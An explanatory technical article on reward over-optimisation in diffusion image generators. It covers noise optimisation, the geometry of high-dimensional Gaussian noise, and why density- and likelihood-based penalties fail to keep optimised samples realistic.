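# Probability regularisation against reward over-optimisation in generative models

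## How does optimising for a reward push generated samples off the training distribution?

Probability regularisation is a method for keeping a generative model's output realistic while an optimiser raises that output's score. A generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into new samples, most often images, that resemble its training data. Users usually also want the image to be attractive or match a written prompt. A reward model is a function that scores a sample on such qualities. If an optimiser pushes the score far enough, the images get worse even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for text-to-image models as a rise in reward scores on images that people judge to be of lower quality.

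Generated samples can be optimised for a reward by retraining the model's weights, by drawing many samples and keeping the best, or by noise optimisation. Noise optimisation keeps the weights of the pretrained network (the base model) fixed and changes the random numbers from which it makes a sample. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that this search can lead to samples unlike anything the base model would ordinarily produce. As a remedy, they proposed probability regularisation, a penalty that grows when the numbers stop looking like a random draw.

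### From noise to image

The base models here are diffusion models. To train one, developers take an image $x_0$ and blend it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, a list of independent numbers from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the blend at noise level $t$ as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

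The coefficient $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The denoiser, a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, takes the blend and the noise level (and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt) and estimates $\epsilon$. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images and random draws of noise. Blends that almost never occur in training contribute almost nothing to this average, so training does little to make the denoiser accurate on them.

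Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws $x_T$ from the standard Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and then steps down through the noise levels. At each level it solves the blending formula for the clean image,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

and blends this prediction with slightly less noise than before:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z_t .$$

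Here $z_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Its strength is

$$\sigma_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}},$$

with a dial $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 0$ the fresh noise disappears, and the starting noise alone determines the image. This deterministic sampler is the one that Song and colleagues named DDIM. At $\eta = 1$ noise enters at every level, as in the older DDPM sampler. The same trained denoiser serves for both. In the continuous-time limit, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, deterministic sampling amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation and stochastic sampling to solving a stochastic one, and the two produce the same distribution of images at every noise level.

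The sampler's output is a fixed function of the random numbers it uses, however many steps it takes. Tang and colleagues write this as $x = M(z)$, where the noise vector $z$ collects all the Gaussian numbers and $M$ is the noise-to-sample map. Each step consists of sums, scalings and one pass through a neural network, all of which are differentiable, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the finished image with respect to every entry of $z$. Storing all the intermediate results for this calculation would exhaust a graphics card's memory, so Tang and colleagues recompute them when needed, a standard technique called gradient checkpointing, which keeps memory use to about 15 gigabytes.

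How many numbers an optimiser can adjust depends on the sampler. For a sample with $d$ dimensions, it can adjust $d$ numbers with deterministic sampling and about $T \cdot d$ with stochastic sampling over $T$ steps. Stable Diffusion v1.5, the open image model in most of the experiments by Tang and colleagues, starts from a compressed image of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, which a decoder later expands into pixels. With 50 stochastic steps, the optimiser can adjust about 819,000 numbers.

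Tang and colleagues chose the stochastic sampler for this reason. For suitable values of $z_1,\dots,z_T$ it reproduces the deterministic sampler exactly, so its best attainable reward is at least as high, and in their experiments the reward also rose faster. The higher or equal reward is guaranteed only when the search is unrestricted. The $z_t$ that reproduce deterministic sampling are scaled-down copies of the denoiser's output and are shorter than a random draw would be, so a penalty on noise that does not look random penalises them.

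### What the reward models measure

The crudest reward in this literature is brightness, the average value of all pixels in the image; darkness is its negative. Both are used as stress tests, and neither depends on the prompt or contains any information about what a picture looks like.

Most of the others build on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors that point in similar directions when the text describes the image. The CLIP score rescales the cosine between the two vectors, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the usual formula as $2.5 \times \max(\cos, 0)$. The score measures how well the image matches the prompt and was not meant to measure beauty.

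The Aesthetic Score is a small network that predicts a rating of an image's beauty from 1 to 10, using CLIP's image vector but not the prompt. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the network's 428,632 training images and found that about 60 per cent came from one English-language photography contest site, and most of the rest from a collection of AI-generated pictures rated by a few hundred enthusiasts. The network's scores reflect this training data. In a set of well-known paintings, it gave 6.5 or more to 168 of 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, a painter of cityscapes, and to one of 762 by Picasso.

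HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward come from comparisons. Annotators look at two images for the same prompt and pick one, and training adjusts a scoring function $s$ so that

$$\Pr(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(x_2)-s(x_1)}}$$

fits their choices. The differences lie in the data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP on the training portion of 798,090 choices by paid annotators. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 choices by users of a web app who were generating pictures for themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, started from BLIP, another image-and-text network, and used 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators. Wu and colleagues tested all of these on their own held-out comparisons:

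| Reward model | Receives the prompt? | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | yes | 65.1% |
| ImageReward | yes | 74.0% |
| Aesthetic Score | no | 76.8% |
| PickScore | yes | 79.8% |
| HPSv2 | yes | 83.3% |

Two annotators agreed with each other 78.1 per cent of the time, so the better reward models predict the choices about as well as another person would. HPSv2's lead is probably overstated, because Wu and colleagues tuned its training settings for accuracy on this same test set. On the ImageReward test set, its accuracy was only 65.7 per cent, against 65.1 for ImageReward. The range of images behind these figures matters more for over-optimisation. Annotators compared photographs and ordinary output from image generators. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of such images, so it does not determine the score of a picture unlike any of them.

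### Climbing the reward

Plain noise optimisation looks for

$$\max_z\; r(M(z)),$$

where $r$ is the reward model. It begins with a random $z$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow z + \ell\,\nabla_z\, r(M(z))$$

with a small step size $\ell$. Each update generates a complete image, scores it, and sends the gradient back through the reward model and then through every denoising step to the noise. Tang and colleagues use Adam, a common refinement of this rule, with a learning rate of 0.01. The approach is still current: *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) applies it to find starting noise from which an image model still produces a concept that its developers tried to remove, and warns that ascent on a single reward can end in high-scoring images full of artefacts.

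Tang and colleagues prove that if $r(M(z))$ is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, then every plain gradient step with step size $\ell < 2/L$ raises the expected reward until the gradient vanishes. The theorem concerns only $r$, so it also holds for steps that ruin the picture.

### Two ways for the score to mislead

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, which we call "shortcut hacking", the optimised samples can exploit a flaw in the reward model to score highly while remaining barely distinguishable from the base model's normal output. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking and we call "off-distribution hacking", the optimised samples leave the base model's support, the region where it assigns nonzero probability.

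Shortcut hacking can occur even with images that a generator would ordinarily produce. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 pairs of generated images in which one image had visible defects and the other, for the same prompt, had none. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward did so in 133, with 7 ties, and the Aesthetic Score in only 84, so on this small set it scored the defective image higher more often than not. Image generators produce duplicated limbs and melted objects even without reward optimisation. A search restricted to ordinary noise can therefore still select a flawed image with a high score, and no penalty on the noise will prevent it.

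Shortcuts and off-distribution samples often occur together. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, prompted Stable Diffusion for an image of a fly and ran the method of Tang and colleagues with the Aesthetic Score as the reward. The resulting image scored high but contained no fly. The Aesthetic Score ignores the prompt, so it did not penalise the missing fly, which makes this a shortcut. Zhai and colleagues stress that noise optimisation also produces images that the base model normally would not, and that a reward model's scores become unreliable on such images. Moving off-distribution can therefore create shortcuts that did not exist among ordinary samples.

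In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the drift from the training distribution to fine detail. They argue that gradient methods raise the score through high-frequency patterns too faint to see, and that this leads to visible artefacts and collapsed textures.

### The ring and the duck

Two demonstrations by Tang and colleagues show off-distribution hacking on its own. For the first they trained a toy diffusion model on points spread evenly over a flat ring, between radius 0.8 and radius 1.2. The reward was

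$$r(x) = -(x_1-1.4)^2-(x_2-1.4)^2,$$

which peaks at the point (1.4, 1.4), nearly 2 units from the centre and well outside the ring. The best that an honest sample can do is to sit on the outer edge at about (0.85, 0.85), for a reward of about −0.61. Before optimisation every sample lay on the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps none did. There is no flaw in this reward to exploit, because it measures exactly what its formula says, and the failure lies wholly in where the samples went.

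The other demonstration used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and brightness as the reward. The first image showed a black duck, but after 50 gradient steps the duck was white. A proper solution would have kept the duck black and brightened its surroundings. Tang and colleagues chose rewards that contradict the prompt because they make this failure easy to provoke and see. The departure is milder than in the ring example because a white duck is a normal image for Stable Diffusion. It is off-distribution only in the sense that it is unlike what the model produces for the prompt "black duck".

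How far the noise drifts depends heavily on the reward. When Tang and colleagues optimised the Aesthetic Score instead of brightness for the same prompt, the noise stayed much closer to an ordinary draw. They think this is because strange images get a lower Aesthetic Score, whereas brightness keeps rising until the image is blank white.

### Why unusual noise gives unusual samples

Tang and colleagues trace the failure to the denoiser. Gradient ascent moves $z$ to values that Gaussian sampling would almost never produce. The denoiser was trained only with Gaussian noise, so its errors on such inputs can be large. The sampler feeds each step's output into the next, which carries those errors through to the image.

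They tested part of this without a reward, by constructing unusual noise vectors by hand. One vector was all zeros, which is the point of highest density but lies far from the typical set, the region where nearly all random draws fall. Stable Diffusion turned it into an image with nothing discernible in it. For another vector, they drew a quarter of the numbers at random and repeated them to fill all four quarters. Each number looked ordinary on its own, but the vector as a whole did not, and the image was poor. For the duck, they tracked a statistic that falls towards zero as noise becomes improbable. It was close to zero after about 20 steps, by which time the duck looked blue.

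These observations show that improbable noise can spoil an image and that, in one run, the noise and the picture went wrong together. Tang and colleagues did not measure the denoiser's error directly, but for the ring, the mathematics of the sampler provides most of the missing evidence. At the last step, the DDIM formula reduces to the predicted clean sample $\hat{x}_0$. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all the training points that could have produced the noisy input, and an average of points on the ring cannot lie more than 1.2 from the centre. With a perfect denoiser, no choice of noise could carry a sample past that radius, so any sample beyond it is due to the network's error.

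In another toy example from the same paper, the map keeps samples on the training distribution. The training points lie on a horizontal line segment and the reward is height. Changing the noise moves the sample along the segment but never off it, so the gradient of the reward with respect to the noise is zero and the search stops where it began. The duck example has no such clear boundary, because nobody can specify the set of all images that fit the caption "black duck".

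### Measuring distance from the base model

To say how far optimisation has moved a whole distribution of samples, researchers mostly use the KL divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

the average, over samples from $p$, of how much more probable $p$ makes them than $q$ does. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and infinite when $p$ places probability where $q$ has none. Methods that retrain a diffusion model by reinforcement learning commonly maximise $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$, where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's distribution and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from it. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution

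$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

in which $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it turns the objective into $\lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which is largest when $p = p^*$. Read backwards, the formula says that the reward equals $\lambda$ times the log-ratio of the tilted to the base distribution, plus a constant, and Zhai and colleagues rely on a relation of this kind in their own method.

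On the ring, the tilted distribution concentrates around (0.85, 0.85) as $\lambda$ shrinks. It never extends past the ring's edge, because the reward factor is multiplied by $p_{\text{base}}$, which is zero beyond the edge. The update rule of plain noise optimisation doesn't include $p_{\text{base}}$, so only the accuracy of $M$ at the noise vector the gradient has reached keeps a sample on the ring.

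## Where do samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie?

A penalty that keeps noise looking random needs a criterion for what random noise looks like. High density is a poor criterion, because the vector with the highest density is the all-zero vector that caused such trouble for Stable Diffusion. Coin flips are the easiest way to see how the densest point can be so unrepresentative, because we can count the outcomes.

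### The likeliest sequence and the usual ones

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so together they have a probability of about 13 per cent. About 97 per cent of runs have between 84 and 96 heads.

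*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) works through a similar coin example and explains that the result seems odd because people naturally group the sequences by their number of heads, whereas the distribution assigns a probability to each individual sequence.

Information theory has a name for the usual sequences. The entropy $H$ of one flip is the average of $-\log_2 p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the face that came up. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the typical set of $N$ flips contains the sequences that satisfy

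$$2^{-N(H+\varepsilon)} \le p(x_1,\dots,x_N) \le 2^{-N(H-\varepsilon)},$$

as *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) sets out. A typical sequence is therefore about as probable as an average one, neither much less probable nor much more. For the 90 per cent coin, $H$ is 0.469 bits, so a typical run of 100 flips has a probability near $2^{-46.9}$. The all-heads sequence has probability $2^{-15.2}$, which is far too high to qualify.

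The typical set holds nearly all the probability when $N$ is large. The quantity $-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ is an average of $N$ independent terms, each with mean $H$, so by the law of large numbers it is likely to be close to $H$. The set still contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, roughly $2^{47}$ out of $2^{100}$ for this coin.

### From sequences to a shell

A Gaussian noise vector $z$ with $d$ entries has density

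$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,e^{-\|z\|^2/2},$$

where $\|z\|$ is the norm, the vector's length. The density depends on nothing else about $z$ and is highest at zero. If the $d$ entries take the place of the $N$ flips, and natural logarithms replace base 2, the definition of the typical set reduces to

$$\frac12\left|\frac{\|z\|^2}{d}-1\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

Samples from a $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian mostly lie near a shell around the origin with radius close to $\sqrt d$ when $d$ is large. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) derives this shell and illustrates it with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution almost never look like it.

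Volume now does the work that counting did for the coin. The probability of landing in a region is its density times its volume, and a sphere of radius $r$ has a surface area that grows as $r^{d-1}$. Multiplying this by the density gives the distribution of the norm, known as the chi distribution:

$$p(r) = \frac{r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}}{2^{d/2-1}\,\Gamma(d/2)} .$$

The denominator, which contains the gamma function $\Gamma$, only makes the probabilities sum to one. The peak lies at $\sqrt{d-1}$.

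For the 16,384 starting numbers of Stable Diffusion v1.5, the radius is $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Moving inwards from radius 128 to 127 multiplies the density by $e^{127.5}$ but divides the sphere's area by about $e^{128.5}$. These factors nearly cancel, so a draw is about 0.37 times as likely to land at radius 127 as at 128. At radius 120, the decrease in area outweighs the increase in density by a factor of more than $10^{28}$.

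### How thin the shell is

The squared norm is a sum of $d$ independent squares, $\|z\|^2 = z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2$, and follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1, because the entries have variance 1. Its variance is 2, because $z_i^4$ has mean 3 and $3 - 1^2 = 2$. The sum therefore has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. When $d = 16{,}384$, the standard deviation is 181, about 1 per cent of the mean.

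The norm is the square root of this sum. Near $d$, a small change in the sum changes its square root by $1/(2\sqrt d)$ times as much, so the standard deviation of the norm is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{2\sqrt d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71 .$$

The dimension cancels. As $d$ grows, the shell moves outwards but keeps the same thickness, so it becomes thinner relative to its radius:

| Numbers in the noise vector | Radius √d | Standard deviation of the norm | Share of the radius |
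|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.66 | 46% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 7% |
| 16,384 (Stable Diffusion v1.5, starting noise) | 128 | 0.71 | 0.55% |
| 819,200 (the same, noise for 50 stochastic steps) | 905 | 0.71 | 0.08% |

A standard deviation does not say how rare large departures are. For that one needs a concentration inequality, a bound on the chance that a statistic of many random numbers lies far from its expected value. Laurent and Massart published the usual one for the squared norm in 2000. For any $x > 0$,

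$$\Pr\!\left(\|z\|^2 - d \ge 2\sqrt{dx} + 2x\right) \le e^{-x}, \qquad \Pr\!\left(d - \|z\|^2 \ge 2\sqrt{dx}\right) \le e^{-x}.$$

The proof starts from Markov's inequality: the chance that a positive quantity exceeds some level is at most its average divided by that level. One applies this to $e^{s(\|z\|^2-d)}$ for a number $s$ between 0 and ½. Since the entries are independent, the average of this exponential is a product of $d$ identical factors $e^{-s}/\sqrt{1-2s}$, and the product is at most $e^{ds^2/(1-2s)}$. Hence

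$$\Pr\!\left(\|z\|^2-d \ge t\right) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{ds^2}{1-2s} - st\right),$$

and the best choice of $s$ gives the first bound. The same argument with $-s$ in place of $s$ gives the second.

StressDream's *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution*, a web page that accompanies a 2026 robotics paper, combines the two bounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\frac{\|z\|^2}{d}-1\right| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{d}} + \frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}.$$

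For $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $d = 16{,}384$, at most one draw in a million has a norm outside the range from 124.1 to 131.9. The bound is fairly tight, since the exact range is about 124.5 to 131.5. The chance of drawing a vector with norm 64 or less, half the usual length, is below $10^{-1000}$, by the second inequality with $x = 2{,}304$.

### Why a log-density penalty fails

A natural way to keep noise optimisation from wandering is to add the log density of the noise to the reward, with a weight $\beta$. For a Gaussian this amounts to

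$$\max_z\; r(M(z)) - \frac{\beta}{2}\|z\|^2 ,$$

apart from a constant. Statisticians use this squared-length penalty routinely to keep parameters small. Here, however, the penalty is smallest at the origin. The log density there is $128^2/2 = 8{,}192$ nats (units of the natural logarithm) above its value on the shell. Among genuine draws, it varies with a standard deviation of only about 90 nats. Even a weight of $\beta = 0.001$ would make the move from the shell to the origin worth 8.2 points of reward, nearly the whole range of the Aesthetic Score.

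The gradient step shows how the penalty acts. With step size $\ell$, the update becomes

$$z \leftarrow (1-\ell\beta)\,z + \ell\,\nabla_z r(M(z)),$$

so every step shortens the vector before adding the reward's contribution. If $\ell\beta$ is 0.01 and the reward gradient is negligible, the norm falls from 128 to 64 in 69 steps. If the reward gradient is not negligible, the search can come to rest only where $z = \nabla_z r(M(z))/\beta$. The length of that vector depends on how steep the reward is and on the chosen weight. It could equal 128 with careful tuning, but nothing in the penalty favours that value.

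Moving the starting noise towards the origin harms the image. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) varied the norm of Stable Diffusion's starting noise while keeping its direction fixed. As the norm moved away from 128 in either direction, the images deteriorated, scored worse on a standard measure of realism, and had their subjects recognised less accurately by a classifier.

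In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) ran Stable Diffusion 2 backwards on photographs to recover a noise vector for each, then mixed 1,250 pairs of these vectors in varying proportions. An equal mix of two independent Gaussian vectors has 71 per cent of the usual length. A classifier recognised the right kind of object in 3.9 per cent of the images made from the mixtures. Rescaling the mixtures to undo the shortening, without changing their direction, raised this to 67.4 per cent.

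*The Geometry of Noise* (2026) suggests why a denoiser might be so sensitive to the length of its input. If the training images occupy few of the available dimensions, most of a noisy input's length comes from the noise. Inputs at different noise levels then lie on separate shells, so the noise level can be inferred from length alone. The network would treat a vector that is too short as a less noisy image, even though it contains no image to recover. The paper makes this argument for denoisers that do not receive the noise level as an input. Stable Diffusion does receive it, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for that model.

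Other generators work best at a different radius. In *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models*, Li (2021) found that Glow, an invertible image generator, works best with noise of about 0.7 times the usual length. Even though Glow works best with shorter noise, a heavy density penalty made its results worse. Li used Glow to sharpen 100 blurred photographs of faces with several values of $\beta$, penalising the density of the finished face, which for this version of Glow is essentially the density of the noise. Values up to 1 changed little. At 10, a measure of perceptual error rose from 0.17 to 0.25, although the pixels matched the originals slightly better. At 100, the perceptual error reached 0.60 and the faces were no longer realistic.

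The repair is to penalise an improbable norm instead of a low density. *D-Flow* (2024), which also steers generators by optimising their starting noise, rejects the squared-length penalty because it pulls towards zero, and uses the chi distribution instead. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(r) = (d-1)\log r - \frac{r^2}{2} + \text{constant}.$$

The first term accounts for volume, which the log-density penalty leaves out, and it moves the best radius from 0 to 127.996. A simpler alternative is the squared distance from the shell, $(\|z\|-\sqrt d)^2$, which *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) includes in its penalty for video models with up to a million noise dimensions. This squared distance averages about ½ for genuine Gaussian samples in any high dimension, because the shell's thickness does not depend on $d$.

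### Why the right length is not enough

Nearly all draws from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian have norms close to $\sqrt d$, but having that norm is little evidence that a vector is a Gaussian sample if an optimiser has chosen its direction. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) mistakenly infers the converse, that a vector with this norm is very likely to be a Gaussian sample, because Gaussian draws have such norms and the distribution is the same in every direction.

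A vector can have a typical norm and log density without resembling a random draw. If all 16,384 entries equal 1, the norm is exactly 128 and the log density is that of an average draw, but the mean of the entries is 1. In a random draw, that mean is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/128. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 also has norm 128, and its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. But its entries all have the same size, whereas in a random draw about a third lie beyond ±1 and the largest is usually around 4. Each entry is also the negative of its neighbours, whereas the entries of a random draw are independent.

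The constant vector and the checkerboard both belong to the typical set as information theory defines it, because for a Gaussian that definition depends only on the norm. The set holds almost all the probability, but its members need not all resemble random draws. Removing these two vectors and everything similar from the shell would still leave almost all the probability. Work on noise optimisation therefore tends to use "typical" in a wider sense. StressDream, for example, describes typical samples as those that satisfy the aggregate statistics expected under the distribution.

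Experiments support the wider sense. Bodin and colleagues gave constant vectors with the most probable norm to a Stable Diffusion model and to the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Neither model produced a proper image, but both produced realistic ones from random draws rescaled to the same norm. In another test, on nine kinds of vector known to fail, checking the norm identified only a minority.

Milder structure also spoils images. Li added a smooth wave to each of the four 64 × 64 layers of a random draw and rescaled the result to norm 128. The wave made up about 6 per cent of the squared length, but Stable Diffusion amplified it into a visible pattern. In another test, the entries were independent but included too many isolated extreme values, which the model amplified.

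Rarity alone does not explain these failures. Fewer than one in ten billion draws lies within 87 degrees of the constant vector, but the same is true of any direction fixed in advance, including that of a noise vector that produces an excellent picture. Bodin and colleagues propose that generation fails when the noise has an extremely unlikely value of some characteristic on which the network depends. They add that such characteristics are hard to list for any given network, so a penalty has to rely on general statistics of randomness, which may miss some of them.

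## Can the likelihood of the finished sample serve as the penalty?

Noise statistics check an image only indirectly. A more direct approach is to penalise samples to which the base model gives a low likelihood:

$$\max_z\; r(M(z)) + \lambda \log p_{\text{base}}(M(z)).$$

On the toy ring this would work perfectly, because any sample off the ring would incur an infinite penalty. Divided by $\lambda$, the formula equals the log density of the tilted distribution, up to a constant, so maximising it finds that distribution's densest point. But that point may look nothing like a typical sample, as in the coin and Gaussian examples.

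### Computing the likelihood

In the continuous-time limit, deterministic sampling carries a noise vector along a smooth path to an image. Let $s$ run from 0 at the noise to 1 at the image, and let $v(x,s)$ be the velocity computed by the network. The path then solves

$$\frac{dx_s}{ds} = v(x_s,s),$$

which researchers call the probability-flow ODE. The density changes along the path because the flow squeezes nearby points together in some places and spreads them apart in others. During a short time $h$, a point $x$ moves to $x + h\,v(x,s)$. Volumes around it grow by the factor $\det(I + h\,\partial v/\partial x)$, which is about $1 + h\,\mathrm{div}\,v$. Here the divergence, $\mathrm{div}\,v$, is the sum of the derivatives $\partial v_i/\partial x_i$. The log density therefore falls by $h\,\mathrm{div}\,v$, and adding up these changes gives

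$$\log p_{\text{base}}(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(z;0,I) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{div}\,v(x_s,s)\,ds .$$

The first term is the log density of the noise, which makes a poor penalty on its own. The integral accounts for the change in volume. To compute the likelihood of an image that the model did not generate, one solves the ODE backwards to find its $z$.

The integral takes a lot of computation because each derivative $\partial v_i/\partial x_i$ needs its own backward pass through the network. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, that means 16,384 passes at every step. The usual shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, draws a random vector $\epsilon$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 and computes $\epsilon^\top(\partial v/\partial x)\,\epsilon$. The off-diagonal terms average to zero, so one pass gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the divergence.

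Ai, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* that an accurate likelihood takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, even with this shortcut. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, their model averaged 3.12 bits with 1,024 steps. It averaged −9.93 with 8 steps and −111.19 with one step, both impossible for real images. Noise optimisation would also need the gradient of the likelihood at every update, which requires differentiating the divergence.

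This formula does not apply to the stochastic sampler that Tang and colleagues use, because many noise vectors lead to the same image. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, derived a way to track the density during stochastic sampling from the denoiser's ordinary outputs, without extra computation. For samples from two CIFAR-10 models, its estimates correlated with the ODE likelihoods at above 0.99. However, they proved that the method overstates the log density on average, by an amount that grows with the denoiser's squared error. Their derivation also assumes random noise, whereas an optimiser selects the noise, possibly where the denoiser is least accurate.

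### One-step generators and cheaper substitutes

Many newer generators produce an image in one or a few steps. Developers usually make them by distillation, which trains a network to jump straight to the point a slow sampler would reach. The network outputs the end of the path but not the divergence along it. One could in principle apply the change-of-variables formula to the whole jump, but the Jacobian matrix for a sample of 16,384 numbers has 268 million entries, and the learned map is not guaranteed to be invertible.

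Ai and colleagues found that most few-step methods can no longer compute likelihoods. They restored this ability by adding a second output to the network, trained to predict the accumulated divergence. With eight steps, one version matched the slow model's 3.12 bits on CIFAR-10. With one step, three versions gave 0.20, 1.62 and 3.51, so the fastest estimates are still rough. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) extends the approach with a training objective designed to scale better. A distilled generator can therefore supply a likelihood, but only if its developers trained it to do so.

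Recent work on reward optimisation tends to avoid calculating the likelihood exactly. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) still describes the likelihood of a finished sample as intractable for flow-based models. The evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-likelihood, takes less computation. For a diffusion model, one computes it by adding random noise to the finished image and measuring how well the denoiser recovers that noise. *RLFR* (2025) uses a related quantity as a reward term for language models. It trains a flow network on latent vectors from high-quality data, freezes the network, and measures how far the velocities of new samples deviate from its predictions. A small deviation corresponds to a high evidence lower bound.

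The original diffusion model could score images from a one-step generator in the same way. But Karczewski and colleagues found that the bound correlates strongly with the likelihood itself, so it would favour much the same images as the likelihood does.

### What high likelihood selects

Karczewski and colleagues built a sampler that steers images towards regions of high density. It generates normally down to a chosen noise level, then follows the stochastic sampler's equation without the random noise. In stochastic sampling, that noise balances a pull towards denser regions, so removing it leaves only the pull. If the training images followed a Gaussian distribution, this procedure would produce the most probable image given the partly denoised one. For real images it is an approximation, but on CIFAR-10, at every noise level tested, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than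 the new sampler's output.

The images were poor. They were blank when the switch came at a high noise level, cartoon-like at a moderate level, and blurry at a low level. The training data contained photographs of faces, churches and everyday objects, but no cartoons.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images at seven levels of blur, including none, the likelihood had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file. The blurring probably inflates this figure, because it makes the images differ in detail far more than ordinary photographs do. A follow-up paper, *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), reported a highest correlation of 84 per cent for a larger model, at an intermediate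 noise level rather than in the finished image.

As with the coin, the usual outcomes vastly outnumber the plain ones, so each textured picture gets only a small share of the probability.

Using likelihood as the penalty would therefore discourage detail. If the reward were brightness, it could even worsen over-optimisation, because the brightest image is blank white and blank images tend to have high likelihoods. The penalty would still have some use, since samples of extremely low density are usually broken, as Karczewski and colleagues note. A small increase in likelihood may also help. Ai and colleagues took a single gradient step on the noise to raise the likelihood before generating each CIFAR-10 image in two steps. The results scored better on FID, a standard measure of realism, than those of a 1,024-step model of the same size. However, their generator was already about as good as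 a 200-step model before this change, and the effect of one small step is weak evidence of what would happen over hundreds of steps while also optimising a reward.

### Images from the wrong dataset

A model can also assign high likelihood to images of entirely the wrong kind. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, the invertible generator that Li later used, on CIFAR-10. Glow's likelihoods are exact and quick to compute, so errors in solving an ODE can't explain the results. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data, averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, that difference means the model assigns a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of an ordinary test image. Likewise, a model trained on pictures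 of clothing averaged 1.833 bits per dimension on handwritten digits and 2.958 on new pictures of clothing.

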